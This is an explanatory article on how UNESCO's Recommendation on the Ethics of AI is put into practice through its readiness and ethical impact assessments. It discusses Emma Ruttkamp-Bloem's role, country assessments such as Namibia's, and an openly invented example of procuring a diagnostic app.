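# Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem on putting UNESCO's AI ethics Recommendation into practice: readiness and impact assessment

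## Who Ruttkamp-Bloem is, and why she wanted more than principles

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem is a South African philosopher of science and technology at the University of Pretoria. From 2020 she chaired the 24 experts who drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation, which is voluntary to apply, on 23 November 2021. UNESCO has since produced two instruments to help carry it out. A country uses the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to find out how prepared it is to govern AI ethically. The Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) is a questionnaire for judging one AI system. Ruttkamp-Bloem helped develop both. She had argued since before the Recommendation was adopted that ethical principles for AI achieve little until people can act on them.

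Much of her earlier work concerned scientific realism and the structure of scientific theories. By 2020 she also led the AI ethics group at South Africa's Centre for AI Research (CAIR), then a network of six universities. That April she joined COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, whose 18 members advise the agency independently, according to the University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020). COMEST had published a preliminary study of AI ethics in 2019, and that November UNESCO's Member States called for a recommendation on the subject. The drafting group began work in March 2020 and had a 24-month term. By the end of June Ruttkamp-Bloem was its chair, as Burger reported in *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* (2020).

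She went on to serve on the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body in 2023 and 2024, according to her biography in *Keynote Speakers* (2025), from the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. That body proposed an international scientific panel on AI, and the UN General Assembly set one up in August 2025, according to IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. In June 2026, according to her signature on a *Call for Papers* she sent out, she was still head of the philosophy department at Pretoria, leader of the CAIR ethics group and chairperson of COMEST. She also held a fellowship at the university's African Institute for Data Science and AI and a seat on a World Economic Forum council on autonomous systems.

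### The Recommendation

The resolution at the front of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) invites Member States to apply the text "on a voluntary basis", through "whatever legislative or other measures may be required". A state that does not apply a provision therefore breaks no treaty, even if the provision is one of the bluntest, such as the passage in paragraph 26 against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Recommendation does have broad support. 193 countries adopted it, according to IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026), an announcement by a research centre that works with UNESCO.

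The drafters declined to fix a single definition of AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. The Recommendation covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", throughout their life cycle, from research and design through use to dismantling. Its contents are in three layers.

| Layer | What it is for | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Four values | Ideals that motivate policy and law | Human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
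| Ten principles | The values in more concrete form | Proportionality and avoiding harm; safety and security; fairness; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; public awareness and literacy; adaptive governance with many parties |
| Eleven policy areas | Actions for Member States | Impact assessment; governance; data; development and cooperation; the environment; gender; culture; education and research; media and information; work and the economy; health |

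Privacy shows how the layers connect. It falls under the value of human rights and dignity. At the level of principles, developers need adequate privacy impact assessments and should build protection into a system's design. Under the policy area on data, governments should adopt or enforce privacy laws and strongly encourage companies to carry out the assessments.

The two instruments originate in paragraphs 49 and 50 of the Recommendation. Paragraph 49 acknowledges that Member States will be at different stages of readiness, whether in science, law, infrastructure, education or the economy, and that readiness is "a dynamic status". UNESCO therefore undertook to develop a methodology to help interested states identify where they stand at a given moment, and to support them in developing a methodology for ethical impact assessment. The Recommendation uses "should" for nearly everything it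 asks of Member States, but paragraph 49 uses "will" for UNESCO, so the firmest commitment in this part of the text is UNESCO's promise to help states that want it.

Under paragraph 50, Member States should introduce frameworks for assessing the benefits and risks of AI systems, and measures to prevent, reduce and monitor the risks. The assessments should cover human rights (above all those of marginalised people), labour rights, the environment and wider social effects, and make it easier for citizens to take part. Paragraph 53 adds that governments should adopt a regulatory framework with a set procedure for such assessments, particularly for public authorities, and should include external review. The results should be open to the public "where appropriate", which gives governments considerable discretion over what to publish.

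### The case for implementation

Ruttkamp-Bloem explained her reasoning in a March 2023 lecture at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste. In her slides, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2023), she first points out that the industry is concentrated, with groups in the United States and China holding the large majority of AI patents. She then lists the downsides of letting companies regulate themselves: bias, weak inclusion, problems of privacy and data ownership, and human rights violations that companies cover with a show of ethics, which she calls "ethics blue-washing". There was also no global standard or benchmark that outsiders could use to check a company's assurances.

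This argument against self-regulation is incomplete, because a list of harms does not show that public rules would have prevented them. Public bodies had also written plenty of ineffective guidance. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, a review of the field, cites the research group AlgorithmWatch, which counted more than 160 ethics documents and found practical means of enforcement in only ten. The review describes guidance from governments and international organisations as well as companies. Its findings support her complaint about principles without consequences, but a UNESCO text could fail in the same way.

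Ruttkamp-Bloem also argues that AI's harms cross borders. She draws on the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who held that modern risks differ in kind from earlier ones because they have no geographic limits and can reach everyone, including future generations. Even a country with strict rules therefore cannot protect its people on its own. She warns of "ethics dumping", in which organisations move practices that would be unacceptable at home to places with weaker rules, and she expects widening inequality to make people everywhere less willing to follow regulation. In a 2024 interview for *Reflections on AI*, from the Munich AI ethics institute TUM IEAI, she said that a single place without protection is a problem for everyone, and that international rules may be the only protection some people have.

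That reasoning supports worldwide rules, but it supports voluntary ones less well, because a state that offers weak protection is free to go on doing so. Her reply depends on the role she sees for values in lawmaking. In 2021, while the draft was under negotiation, she told the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, that values lack the standing of law but are meant to guide lawmakers as they write it. In the same interview, *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, she called ethics much more dynamic than international law, though she insisted that all legislation must comply with human rights.

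Starting from values also helped with the drafting. Ruttkamp-Bloem described how the group drew on several traditions to build one new value, at first called "living in harmony". Ubuntu, which came from Africa, is the idea that a person is a person through others, so denying someone else's dignity means denying your own. Latin American and Asian members contributed the idea of harmony between people and the natural environment. In the adopted text, the new value became that of peaceful, just and interconnected societies. She said people follow rules more readily when the rules are in terms they recognise from their own culture. This is plausible, but only the later conduct of states can confirm it.

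### What makes a text actionable

Ruttkamp-Bloem had already taken the last step, which leads to the instruments, in December 2020, while the Recommendation was being drafted. She begins her conference paper *The quest for actionable AI ethics* (2020) by observing that AI ethics guidelines seemed, on the whole, to have no significant effect on practice. In her view, trustworthy AI was in danger of becoming "nothing more than a nice ideal".

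As a remedy, she proposes that AI ethics draw on several disciplines, rest on concrete research, and work as a dynamic system based on virtue ethics. Virtue ethics is the tradition, going back to Aristotle, that puts character and good judgement before rules or the calculation of consequences. She wants everyone involved in AI, from programmers to officials, to be able to take responsibility for their own actions and hold others accountable for theirs. Because a rulebook alone will not produce such people, she treats academia, civil society, policy-making and the private sector as points on one continuum of interests. She calls the hoped-for result "AI ethics capital" and considers it essential if trustworthy AI is to last.

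The Recommendation uses some similar vocabulary, describing ethics in paragraph 1 as "a dynamic basis" for evaluating and guiding AI. That paragraph's reference points are human dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm, and it does not mention virtue. Because 24 people drafted the text and governments then negotiated it, the overlap is weak evidence of who contributed which idea.

The Trieste lecture turned the demand for actionability into three tests: a text must be concrete enough to make an impact, firm and open enough to ensure adherence, and flexible enough to remain valid. On the slide, an arrow runs from these tests to "Readiness status & policy actions", with the passage from paragraph 49 underneath.

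The arrow leaves out some reasoning, which her other statements help to fill in. Being concrete means telling a government what to do, and the eleven policy areas are an attempt at this. But governments start from very different positions. When she became chair in 2020, she told Burger that countries' unequal readiness for AI was one reason no global instrument existed. An instruction to audit algorithms in public services means little to a state that has no auditors or data protection authority. So somebody has to establish each country's starting point before the policy actions can have any effect there.

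The second test involves a tension between firmness, which requires the same values and principles everywhere, and openness, which requires room for each country to decide how and when to act on them. A readiness assessment allows for both because it holds every country to the same standard but lets them reach it in different ways. Suppleness explains the word "dynamic". Laws and technology change, and institutions grow or lose staff, so a finding about readiness describes a country at one date and becomes outdated. On this view, a low result is a reason to begin building capacity, and a high one doesn't guarantee that the country will stay ready.

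Governments risk treating a completed assessment as an end in itself. Ruttkamp-Bloem saw this early. In the Rathenau Instituut interview, she warned against a document for which governments had merely "ticked all the technical boxes". People might still have no reason to trust the systems around them, and she said trust has to be earned continuously and in every context.

### The objection that nobody has to comply

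A simpler complaint from critics of AI ethics is that the law cannot enforce ethical principles, so nobody can use them to hold a company to account for a harmful system. *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* quotes the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, who calls such principles "essentially weak" for this reason. The Recommendation can be criticised in the same way, because a government can vote for it and then change nothing at home.

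Ruttkamp-Bloem concedes much of this. AI ethics "is soft law", she told TUM IEAI, and in some cases it cannot do for governance what human rights law can. International law remains the minimum for any governance of AI. But she sees a different role for ethics, which is to enable responsible AI and give the first warning when human rights are at risk. Ethical reflection can begin when a new use of AI appears, before there is a court case or a bill, and its conclusions can then inform the law.

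The Recommendation gives this answer more support than its voluntary status suggests, because much of what it recommends is binding national law. Besides a regulatory framework for impact assessments, it recommends that Member States enact strong enforcement mechanisms and remedies for harm, and introduce liability rules where they need them. If a parliament passes such a law, companies in that country must obey it, even though the Recommendation itself is voluntary. However, nothing in the argument gives an unwilling government a reason to pass one.

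Her claim about speed is also open to doubt, because putting ethical thinking into practice has been slow, even if the thinking itself moves quickly. In September 2026, almost five years after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, its deputy director-general Asa Regner opened the agency's fourth global forum on AI ethics, in Riyadh, by saying that "governance struggles to keep pace". How to turn principles into practice was still on the agenda, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

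Ruttkamp-Bloem has grown uneasy about how AI ethics became practical. In the abstract of her October 2025 keynote for AIES, she divides the field's history into phases. Until about 2020 there were "reams of documents" full of abstract principles. Around 2021 people realised that most of these had no impact, and a "technical turn" followed, from the "what" of AI ethics to the "how". She worries that this turn changed the subject from ethics to safety and from harm to risk. She proposes asking the "why", meaning which conditions allow a society to thrive in its dealings with AI and to withstand the harm it may do, rather than focusing on regulating the technology. By "how" she mainly means technical work such as testing an algorithm for bias, so the keynote does not reject UNESCO's instruments. It does imply a demanding standard for them, since a completed questionnaire would have little value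 unless it led the people who filled it in to reason about those conditions.

### Who wrote the two instruments

UNESCO's Secretariat wrote the readiness methodology with an expert group of more than 20 people. Ruttkamp-Bloem's biography for AIES says she "contributed to development" of the implementation instruments. An earlier biography, World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*, lists her in 2022 as a member of the expert group working on implementation. Neither biography attributes a particular question, chapter or design choice to her. Her published arguments explain why she wanted such instruments, but they are poor evidence for why a given question is in them.

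When Ruttkamp-Bloem spoke in Trieste in March 2023, UNESCO was still developing both tools. She presented them as the first item in a wider plan. The plan also included a roster of experts UNESCO could send to countries for targeted training and advice, a women's network to lead on gender, an online observatory and the yearly global forum. She has remained a member of the roster and the network.

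## How a country assesses its readiness, and what the assessments have found

UNESCO launched the readiness assessment on 13 December 2022 in Prague, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. The full text, *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), contains a plan for carrying out the assessment and more than 150 questions and indicators. A country that completes it should have a report and a roadmap for improving. UNESCO uses the findings to decide what help to offer the country in building capacity, which includes the ability to assess AI systems against the Recommendation and the people, infrastructure, policies and rules needed to deal with AI's effects.

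### The steps of an assessment

1. A government asks UNESCO for an assessment, or UNESCO's field offices and headquarters propose the country.
2. UNESCO seeks the backing of senior politicians, so that ministries cooperate with the assessors. At the same time it sets up a National Stakeholder Team, ideally with members from UNESCO, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, universities, civil society and business.
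3. A local consultant coordinates the team and merges its members' contributions. Where money is short, one consultant may cover several countries. A member of UNESCO's headquarters staff supports the team, and an international expert in AI ethics can join if necessary.
4. At a launch event, politicians show their support in public, UNESCO trains the team, and everyone agrees on a plan with milestones.
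5. The team gathers its answers. UNESCO can fill in many of the figures beforehand from international datasets, which leaves the team to correct them and to research laws and policies. At a mid-term workshop the team looks at what is still missing, and it may go back to senior officials for data that proved hard to get.
6. At a concluding workshop the team presents a draft report to a wider group for comment. UNESCO also introduces the Ethical Impact Assessment there.
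7. UNESCO publishes the final report on its online observatory. The report includes the roadmap, which UNESCO draws up in consultation with the government and which names the institutions the country should build or strengthen. The government can ask for a new assessment later to track its progress.

UNESCO wrote this outline for its field offices and describes it as an example to adapt to each country and the available budget. Two countries that have completed an assessment may therefore have done quite different amounts of work.

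### What the team has to find out

The questionnaire opens with five general questions. One is whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. The rest of the questionnaire covers five dimensions.

| Dimension | Examples of what the team has to answer |
|---|---|
| Legal | Does the national AI strategy include a budget for the measures it recommends? Is there a special approval process before the purchase of an AI system? |
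| Social and cultural | Is there online material to train AI systems in the country's indigenous languages? How wide is the gap in internet use between town and countryside? |
| Scientific and educational | What proportion of schools have internet access for teaching? How many publications on AI ethics does the country produce per capita? |
| Economic | What share of job vacancies require AI skills? Do companies buy their AI services at home or import them? |
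| Technical | How many kilometres away is the nearest data centre? What share of the population has electricity? |

Answers to the legal questions are mostly descriptions, while answers to the economic questions are mostly numbers. For almost every law or policy, UNESCO adds a follow-up question about whether anyone has assessed how well it works. If a country has a national AI strategy, UNESCO asks ten follow-up questions, including whether the government consulted people outside government, whether there is a detailed plan for carrying out the strategy, and who monitors the results. These questions make it hard for a government to hide from a careful team that a strategy that looks good has no funding.

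Some of the indicators suit rich countries better. For example, the team has to work out how many Kaggle grandmasters (people with the top rank in a series of online data science contests) the country has per capita. In a country with none, that figure is little help in deciding what to do next, and the figure for electricity is far more useful.

UNESCO also asks the team to look for the cause of each gap. A country may lack money, skilled people or political agreement, and each calls for a different remedy.

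### Why there is no league table

UNESCO states that it does not aim to rank countries against each other. It wants them to exchange good practice and discuss which data to collect. It leaves room for comparing countries on particular topics, and many of the indicators are scores that other organisations have published. One indicator is a country's place in a ranking by the online education company Coursera. But UNESCO provides no weights or formula for an overall score.

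There are good reasons to leave out an overall score. Somebody would have to decide how to weigh distance from a data centre against a missing privacy law. A ranking would also give governments a motive to hide gaps that they might disclose if they expected help. The drawback is weaker outside pressure, because opposition parties and newspapers cannot point to a country's fall in the ranking.

UNESCO relies on exchange between governments instead, and its global forum is one of the main places where this happens. DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes the September 2026 meeting in Riyadh, which UNESCO hosted with Saudi Arabia, as a platform for advancing the Recommendation in all Member States and sharing experience across regions. According to Xinhua, the head of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, told the opening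 session that countries should start from common principles and tailor their policies to their own priorities and cultures. The readiness assessment allows this tailoring, but a government can abuse it by describing almost any omission as a national priority.

### Namibia's assessment

Namibia was among the first African countries to try the methodology. Its survey was under way by April 2024 (Kadhila, *UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment underway in Namibia*, 2024). The government launched the report on 11 August 2025. The National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST) produced it with UNESCO and with support from the government of Japan (Tech Africa News, *Namibia Unveils Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report*, 2025).

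The clearest gaps were legal. Namibia had no national AI strategy and no law specific to AI, and the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation also listed the lack of laws on AI procurement among the main findings. Bills on data protection and cybercrime existed, but parliament had not passed them. CIPIT's *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an analysis from a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, highlights the finding that responsibility for digital policy was split among the ICT ministry, the education ministry, the NCRST and the prime minister's office, with unclear mandates and a risk of duplicated work.

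On the social side, the education minister, Sanet Steenkamp, described divides by gender, geography, income and disability in a speech that her deputy, Dino Ballotti, delivered at the launch. She said that public awareness of AI was low and that the media and civil society had limited capacity to deal with the subject. She also called AI research and private-sector involvement, which make up much of the economic dimension, "nascent". Shalihaxwe's *AI readiness stalled by policy shortfall* reports the speech at length. According to Gaiseb's *Namibia assesses AI readiness*, Ballotti added that government investment was lacking.

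In 2023, 1,311 of Namibia's 2,004 schools, or 65.4 percent, had an internet connection. Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026), who all work for the NCRST, quote this figure from the readiness report in *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration*. They also cite DataReportal figures that put 3G mobile coverage at 92.7 percent, while only 64.4 percent of the population used the internet. A lack of signal can therefore explain only a small part of the problem. Peters and her co-authors point to poor electricity coverage in rural areas. The readiness report also treats affordability and access to devices as urgent, according to van der Walt in *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*.

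Based on these gaps, the assessment recommends that Namibia write a national AI strategy, set up an advisory council with members from different sectors, and create a national institute for responsible AI. It also recommends that the country pass laws on transparency and accountability, and test AI systems rigorously before relying on them in critical infrastructure. Other recommendations concern broadband, ethics in school and university curricula, public awareness campaigns, and updating the national gender policy to take account of digital life.

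These gaps have different causes. Connecting schools mostly takes money, while training policymakers to understand AI takes years and good teachers. Passing a data protection bill that has already been drafted mainly requires a government willing to give it parliamentary time. Of the three, progress on the bill since the launch is the easiest to check.

That record is modest. The Brief's *Namibia finalising AI, data security laws* (2025) reported in June 2025, two months before the launch, that Namibia was preparing bills on AI, data protection and cybercrime. CGTN (2026) reported that in January 2026 the government promised to speed up the "long-delayed" data protection and cybercrime laws and planned to resume consultations on the cybercrime law on 2 February. In an undated country profile, Digital Watch calls data protection Namibia's most consequential unresolved issue and reports no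 verified standalone law in force. The NCRST was still developing the national AI strategy when Peters and colleagues wrote their account in 2026.

More has happened in education. The NCRST is running UNESCO-funded projects to bring coding and AI into the school curriculum, and the Namibia University of Science and Technology now offers the country's first bachelor's degree in AI, with help from the central bank. The development plan for 2025 to 2031 makes AI a priority and calls for an AI research centre. Little of this can be confidently credited to the readiness report, because AI was already in the draft plan when the report came out. The assessment had been running for more than a year by then and may have influenced the drafters, but the dates alone don't show whether it did. Half a year is also a short time to write a national strategy.

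Lameck Amugongo, a specialist in AI and its ethics, thinks Namibia's readiness assessment was largely a waste. In The Namibian's *Why Namibia’s AI future won’t be found in a report*, he argues that most of its recommendations repeat those of an earlier government task force on the "fourth industrial revolution". He is right about the overlap, as the task force had already proposed a national AI institute in 2022. He would rather spend the money on electricity and computer labs for 14 rural schools a year for five years.

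Computer labs for seventy schools would matter a great deal to the children in them, but that is only about a tenth of the 693 schools that were offline in 2023. The labs also wouldn't settle which ministry is responsible for AI. Amugongo also objects that the report confuses AI policy with data protection, noting that the United States leads the world in AI without a single federal data protection law. This is a fair point about how to build an AI industry, but UNESCO is asking whether a country can use AI without harming its people. A privacy law bears directly on that because AI systems process personal data on a large scale. His complaint about repetition is harder to answer, because if a task force gave the same advice in 2022 and little came of it, Namibia's problem was not a lack of advice.

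### Other countries, and how many have finished

The Office of the Prime Minister of Jamaica's *UNESCO Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report for Jamaica* credits the country with strong data protection laws and growing digital access, but finds that research, infrastructure and access still need work. The Maldives was the first country in South Asia to complete and publish an assessment. Plus.mv's *Maldives First in South Asia to Complete UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment* describes gaps in infrastructure, regulation and education. The government was then preparing an AI masterplan for 2025 to 2035. In Cambodia, legislation on personal data was still in progress, according to the summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) in the OECD's database of AI policies.

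The assessments for Namibia, Jamaica and the Maldives all list infrastructure as a weakness. The problem may be common, but a standard questionnaire also tends to lead teams towards standard conclusions. A government learns little from being told to "improve infrastructure". The finding that Namibia has four overlapping authorities is more useful because it is specific to that country.

Larger states have also taken part. India presented its report at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. Its IT ministry launched the report with UNESCO, the government's IndiaAI Mission helped develop it, and a private American foundation supported the work, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. The UN Development Programme published Bangladesh's report, *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), on its website in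 November 2025. Kazakhstan was only starting its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

Totals of participating countries combine those that have just held a launch event with those that have a finished roadmap, so they measure interest in the assessment better than results. Kadhila wrote in April 2024 that more than 50 countries were taking part, when Namibia itself was still more than a year from publishing. *RAM Methodology*, from ILIA, a Latin American index of AI development, lists 14 countries in that region as carrying out the assessment and names Chile as the first in the world to complete it.

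### South Africa's withdrawn policy

Gaiseb's August 2025 list of southern African states assessing their readiness includes Ruttkamp-Bloem's country, along with Botswana, Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe. The list does not separate states that had finished from those that had only begun.

South Africa had been working on an AI policy since 2024. The cabinet approved a draft, and the government published it on 10 April 2026 for 60 days of public comment, with a final version due by March 2027, according to Michalsons' *Draft South Africa National AI Policy published for comment*. Its six pillars included capacity and talent development, as well as responsible governance. ITWeb reported that regulations and guidelines were to follow in 2027/28. South Africa would have joined Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia, which already had national AI policies. But the government withdrew the draft on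 26 April, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

South Africa has a national network of AI researchers and the chair of UNESCO's drafting group, so a shortage of people who understand AI ethics probably doesn't explain its lack of a policy. The episode also shows why the Recommendation calls readiness "a dynamic status". A team filling in the questionnaire on 20 April would have recorded that a national policy was out for comment, and would have had to remove that answer a week later.

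### How an assessment can go wrong

The most common problem is missing data. UNESCO accepts that a team may be unable to answer every question, but asks it to cover at least every category. If an international dataset leaves a country out, the team may use local figures, even ones that are not fully comparable. Such gaps are likely, since the OECD policy database that UNESCO recommends for the legal questions covered 69 countries and territories in 2023, little more than a third of the number of states that adopted the Recommendation. Signs of missing data in a report include figures that are several years old and general statements in place of numbers. UNESCO treats a gap as a finding because it shows the government what data to start collecting. This works for data on schools' internet connections, but less well for the efficacy of a law, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards if no records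 were kept.

A more serious difficulty is that the assessors depend on the government they are assessing. They need its political support to begin and its data to continue, and UNESCO consults it on the roadmap. As a safeguard, UNESCO's main text provides for an independent consultant or research organisation to conduct the assessment, but the annex mentions only that a local consultant "could be hired" to coordinate the team. In Namibia the NCRST produced the report, although it also funds AI research, leads the country's AI development and is now writing the strategy. According to Peters and colleagues, the report describes the NCRST's own continued support for AI research as a sign of concrete commitment.

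The Namibian report was nevertheless frank about the country's gaps. It found no strategy, no data protection law and no rules for buying AI, and a minister repeated the main gaps in a public speech. Having academics, businesses and civil society on the team probably helps keep the report frank, as does showing the draft to outsiders before publication. Dependence on governments may do more damage through the questions that are left out. The Recommendation opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, yet none of the questions is directly about whether the state does either. The questionnaire deals mainly with a country's laws and resources, and much less with its government's conduct. Participation is also voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline.

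UNESCO asks whether a national AI strategy has a budget, a detailed plan, a body in charge and a way of monitoring progress. It does not require any of these for the roadmap that comes out of the assessment. The recommendations in Steenkamp's speech, as Shalihaxwe reported them, included no sums or deadlines. A government can easily welcome a roadmap like that and then not act on it, which is close to what Ruttkamp-Bloem feared in 2021 when she warned against ticking boxes. With little effort, the team could check its roadmap against UNESCO's own questions about strategies before publishing it.

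Finally, a single assessment cannot measure change. UNESCO intends the process to be cyclical and keeps the documents from the first round so that a later team can build on them. But it sets no interval, and the government has to request each assessment. A government that has done little since its first report has little reason to ask for another. Until it does, anyone who wants to know whether policy has changed must rely on outside observers, as with Namibia's data protection law. A second assessment could show that something had changed, but not that the first assessment caused it. It would still be useful in Namibia, where a new team could find out fairly quickly whether the data protection bill has become law and how many of those 693 schools are now online.

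## How an AI system is assessed before a government buys it

One gap in Namibia was the lack of a law on how public bodies should buy AI. The second instrument, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), is for officials who buy AI systems. A procurement team fills it in to check whether a system fits the Recommendation and to make information about the system public. Companies and public bodies that build their own systems can also use it.

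The University of Twente credits the philosopher Philip Brey with developing an earlier approach with the same name as UNESCO's assessment, and UNESCO itself called the field of AI impact assessments "already rather crowded". UNESCO drew on the OECD for describing a system, the Alan Turing Institute in London for rating harms, and the UN's principles on business and human rights for the general method. It focused on procurement because many algorithms enter sensitive public services that way. A ministry also has the most power over a supplier before it signs a contract, because it can still refuse to buy.

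### The scoping questions

The team begins by describing the problem the system should solve, who will use it, how competent they are, and whether they can opt out of its output, correct it or reverse it. The team also records what the system depends on. If the supplier built it on an existing model like ChatGPT, the team notes that model's risks, such as biases the supplier cannot control.

Next the team has to justify using AI at all. UNESCO asks whether the team considered simpler computing or options without an algorithm, and why it prefers the AI system. Requiring the buyer to raise this question is useful because a supplier has little reason to do so.

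The team then states whether anyone intends the system for social scoring or mass surveillance, and whether others could adapt it for those purposes. The readiness assessment does not include these questions. Here they are almost a pass-or-fail test, because the team is supposed to establish that the Recommendation does not prohibit the project before going any further, but they apply only to systems that a government chooses to assess. The team also states whether the effects could be irreversible or a matter of life and death, as with prison sentences or medical treatment. In those cases the Recommendation requires a human to make the final decision.

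The third part covers the team. It records who has final authority and who is responsible for each piece of the work. Members also do a Turing Institute exercise in which they consider how their backgrounds affect which harms they are likely to notice.

Finally, the team plans how to consult the people the system will affect. It must work out who needs the system most, who has the least power to influence it, and how much their views will count. A written plan gives the people consulted something to hold officials to, though officials can still ignore the answers.

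### The questions on each principle

The seven sections in the second half of the questionnaire cover eight of the Recommendation's ten principles. The scoping questions already address the other two, proportionality and multi-stakeholder governance.

| Section | Examples of what the team has to answer |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | If somebody corrupted the training data, how would you know? How often will you test the system in future? |
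| Fairness | Is the system less accurate for some groups? Do the training data differ from the data it will process in use? |
| Sustainability | Have you measured the power it consumes? What will happen to the hardware afterwards? |
| Privacy | Is each type of data necessary? Can users have their data deleted? |
| Human oversight | Who can override a decision? Is there a risk that people will rely on the system too much? |
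| Transparency and accountability | Can people appeal, and how long does a review take? Does the system make decisions that the people in charge lack the expertise to criticise? |
| Awareness and literacy | Is there information online in language the public can understand? Can people report problems easily? |

Each section ends with two tables, one for the good effects the team expects and one for the bad. The tables are meant to catch what the set questions miss, since a system can have every safeguard on the list and still do harm where a government wants to use it.

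### How the team rates a harm

For every harm the team gives four judgements.

| Judgement | Levels | What they mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Moderate or minor, serious, critical, catastrophic | Serious harm to people's dignity or integrity is temporary and critical harm lasts. Catastrophic harm includes death and irreversible injury. |
| Scope | No fixed levels | Who feels the effect directly, indirectly or unexpectedly, and for how long, from the short term to later generations |
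| Remediability | High, medium, low, very low | How easily people can get back to where they were. Annoyance is at the easy end, worsening health is "low" and death is "very low". |
| Likelihood | Low, medium, high, very high | From improbable to highly probable, without percentages |

The team then describes how far the existing safeguards reduce the harm and what further steps it will take. It also decides in advance which events would make it stop the system immediately and which would call for an investigation and redress. The team assesses good effects more simply, by rating their significance, scope and likelihood.

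UNESCO provides no formula for combining these ratings, no total score and no pass mark. Multiplying the ratings would be a mistake, because irreversible injury already counts towards gravity and including remediability would count it twice. A total could also let small conveniences for millions of people outweigh a few deaths. But without a pass mark, a ministry can rate a harm as catastrophic and very likely, list some countermeasures, and still buy the system.

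A score can serve the narrower purpose of showing whether a team is making progress, but it doesn't settle whether a government should buy the product. Adomaitis, Israel-Jost and Grinbaum (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a four-level method for tracking how far a team has built ethical reflection into a design. They tried it on a generator of facial sketches for the police and on an industrial robot that works alongside people, and report that it led to concrete design changes in both.

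### Who answers the questions

Procurement officials often know little about how a product works, so they cannot fill in the whole assessment themselves. UNESCO lets them decide how to divide the work and offers two examples.

In the first, the team does not own the data the system will use and doesn't yet know exactly what the system will look like. It can describe the project, explain why AI is proportionate and settle some of the roles. The team either puts most of the other questions to bidders in the tender, where the answers can help it choose a supplier, or postpones them until it has one.

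In the second, the team wants an image recognition system based on its own collection of images and has already consulted the people concerned. It can therefore also complete the consultation section, most of the privacy section and some of the questions about bias in the data.

The team may leave the consultation section for later or send it to bidders, although UNESCO says elsewhere that a consultation plan belongs in the early stages of design. If the team waits until it has chosen a supplier, the people affected can no longer influence the most important decision, whether to buy the system at all.

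### An invented example: a diagnostic app

In 2021 Ruttkamp-Bloem told the Rathenau Instituut about a "digital doctor" app that its makers first introduced in Tanzania. She said it was worthless there because all its data came from the Global North, and that it took almost two years to become useful. The sellers had presented it as a solution to all kinds of medical problems, but she said it created more. Her account is hard to check because she named neither the app nor the company and gave no error rates. Her explanation is plausible, though, and the impact assessment includes a question about differences between the training data and the data in use.

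The following case and its figures are invented. A health ministry wants an app that tells nurses in rural clinics which patients with a cough and fever need to go to hospital. The supplier developed the app with patients abroad and advertises an accuracy of 94 percent. Because of the question about training data, the ministry decides to test the app on local patients as well.

| | Patients abroad | Local patients |
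|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct advice | 940 (94%) | 860 (86%) |
| Sent to hospital unnecessarily | 52 of 900 | 105 of 900 |
| Seriously ill but sent home | 8 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

An accuracy of 86 percent may sound acceptable, but the app sends home more than a third of the local patients who are seriously ill. Nurses with a paper checklist miss 20 in 100. The ministry therefore has its answer to the scoping question about options without an algorithm: for now, the checklist is better. The supplier offers to retrain the app on local data, and the ministry decides to continue on conditions. Its table of harms for the fairness section contains this row:

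| Column | The ministry's entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | The app sends seriously ill patients home because it learned from a different population |
| Gravity | Catastrophic, since some of them could die |
| Scope | Patients and nurses directly, families indirectly; short-term for the illness, long-term for confidence in the clinics |
| Remediability | Very low |
| Likelihood | Very high without retraining |
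| Existing safeguards | A nurse can overrule the app, but may come to rely on it |
| Further measures | Retraining, a new local test, and training for nurses on the app's errors |
| Stop immediately if | The app misses more patients than the checklist does |
| Investigate if | A patient whom the app sent home later needs emergency care; review within 14 days |

The ministry can turn most of these entries into terms of the contract:

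- The supplier retrains the app and receives the main payment only if an independent test shows that it misses no more than 15 in 100 seriously ill local patients.
- A nurse makes the final decision about every patient, and the supplier trains the nurses to recognise the app's typical mistakes.
- The ministry can switch the app off without penalty if a regular check finds that it misses more than 20 in 100. Clinics then go back to the checklist.
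- The supplier announces every change to the model 30 days ahead, and the ministry can repeat the test before accepting it.
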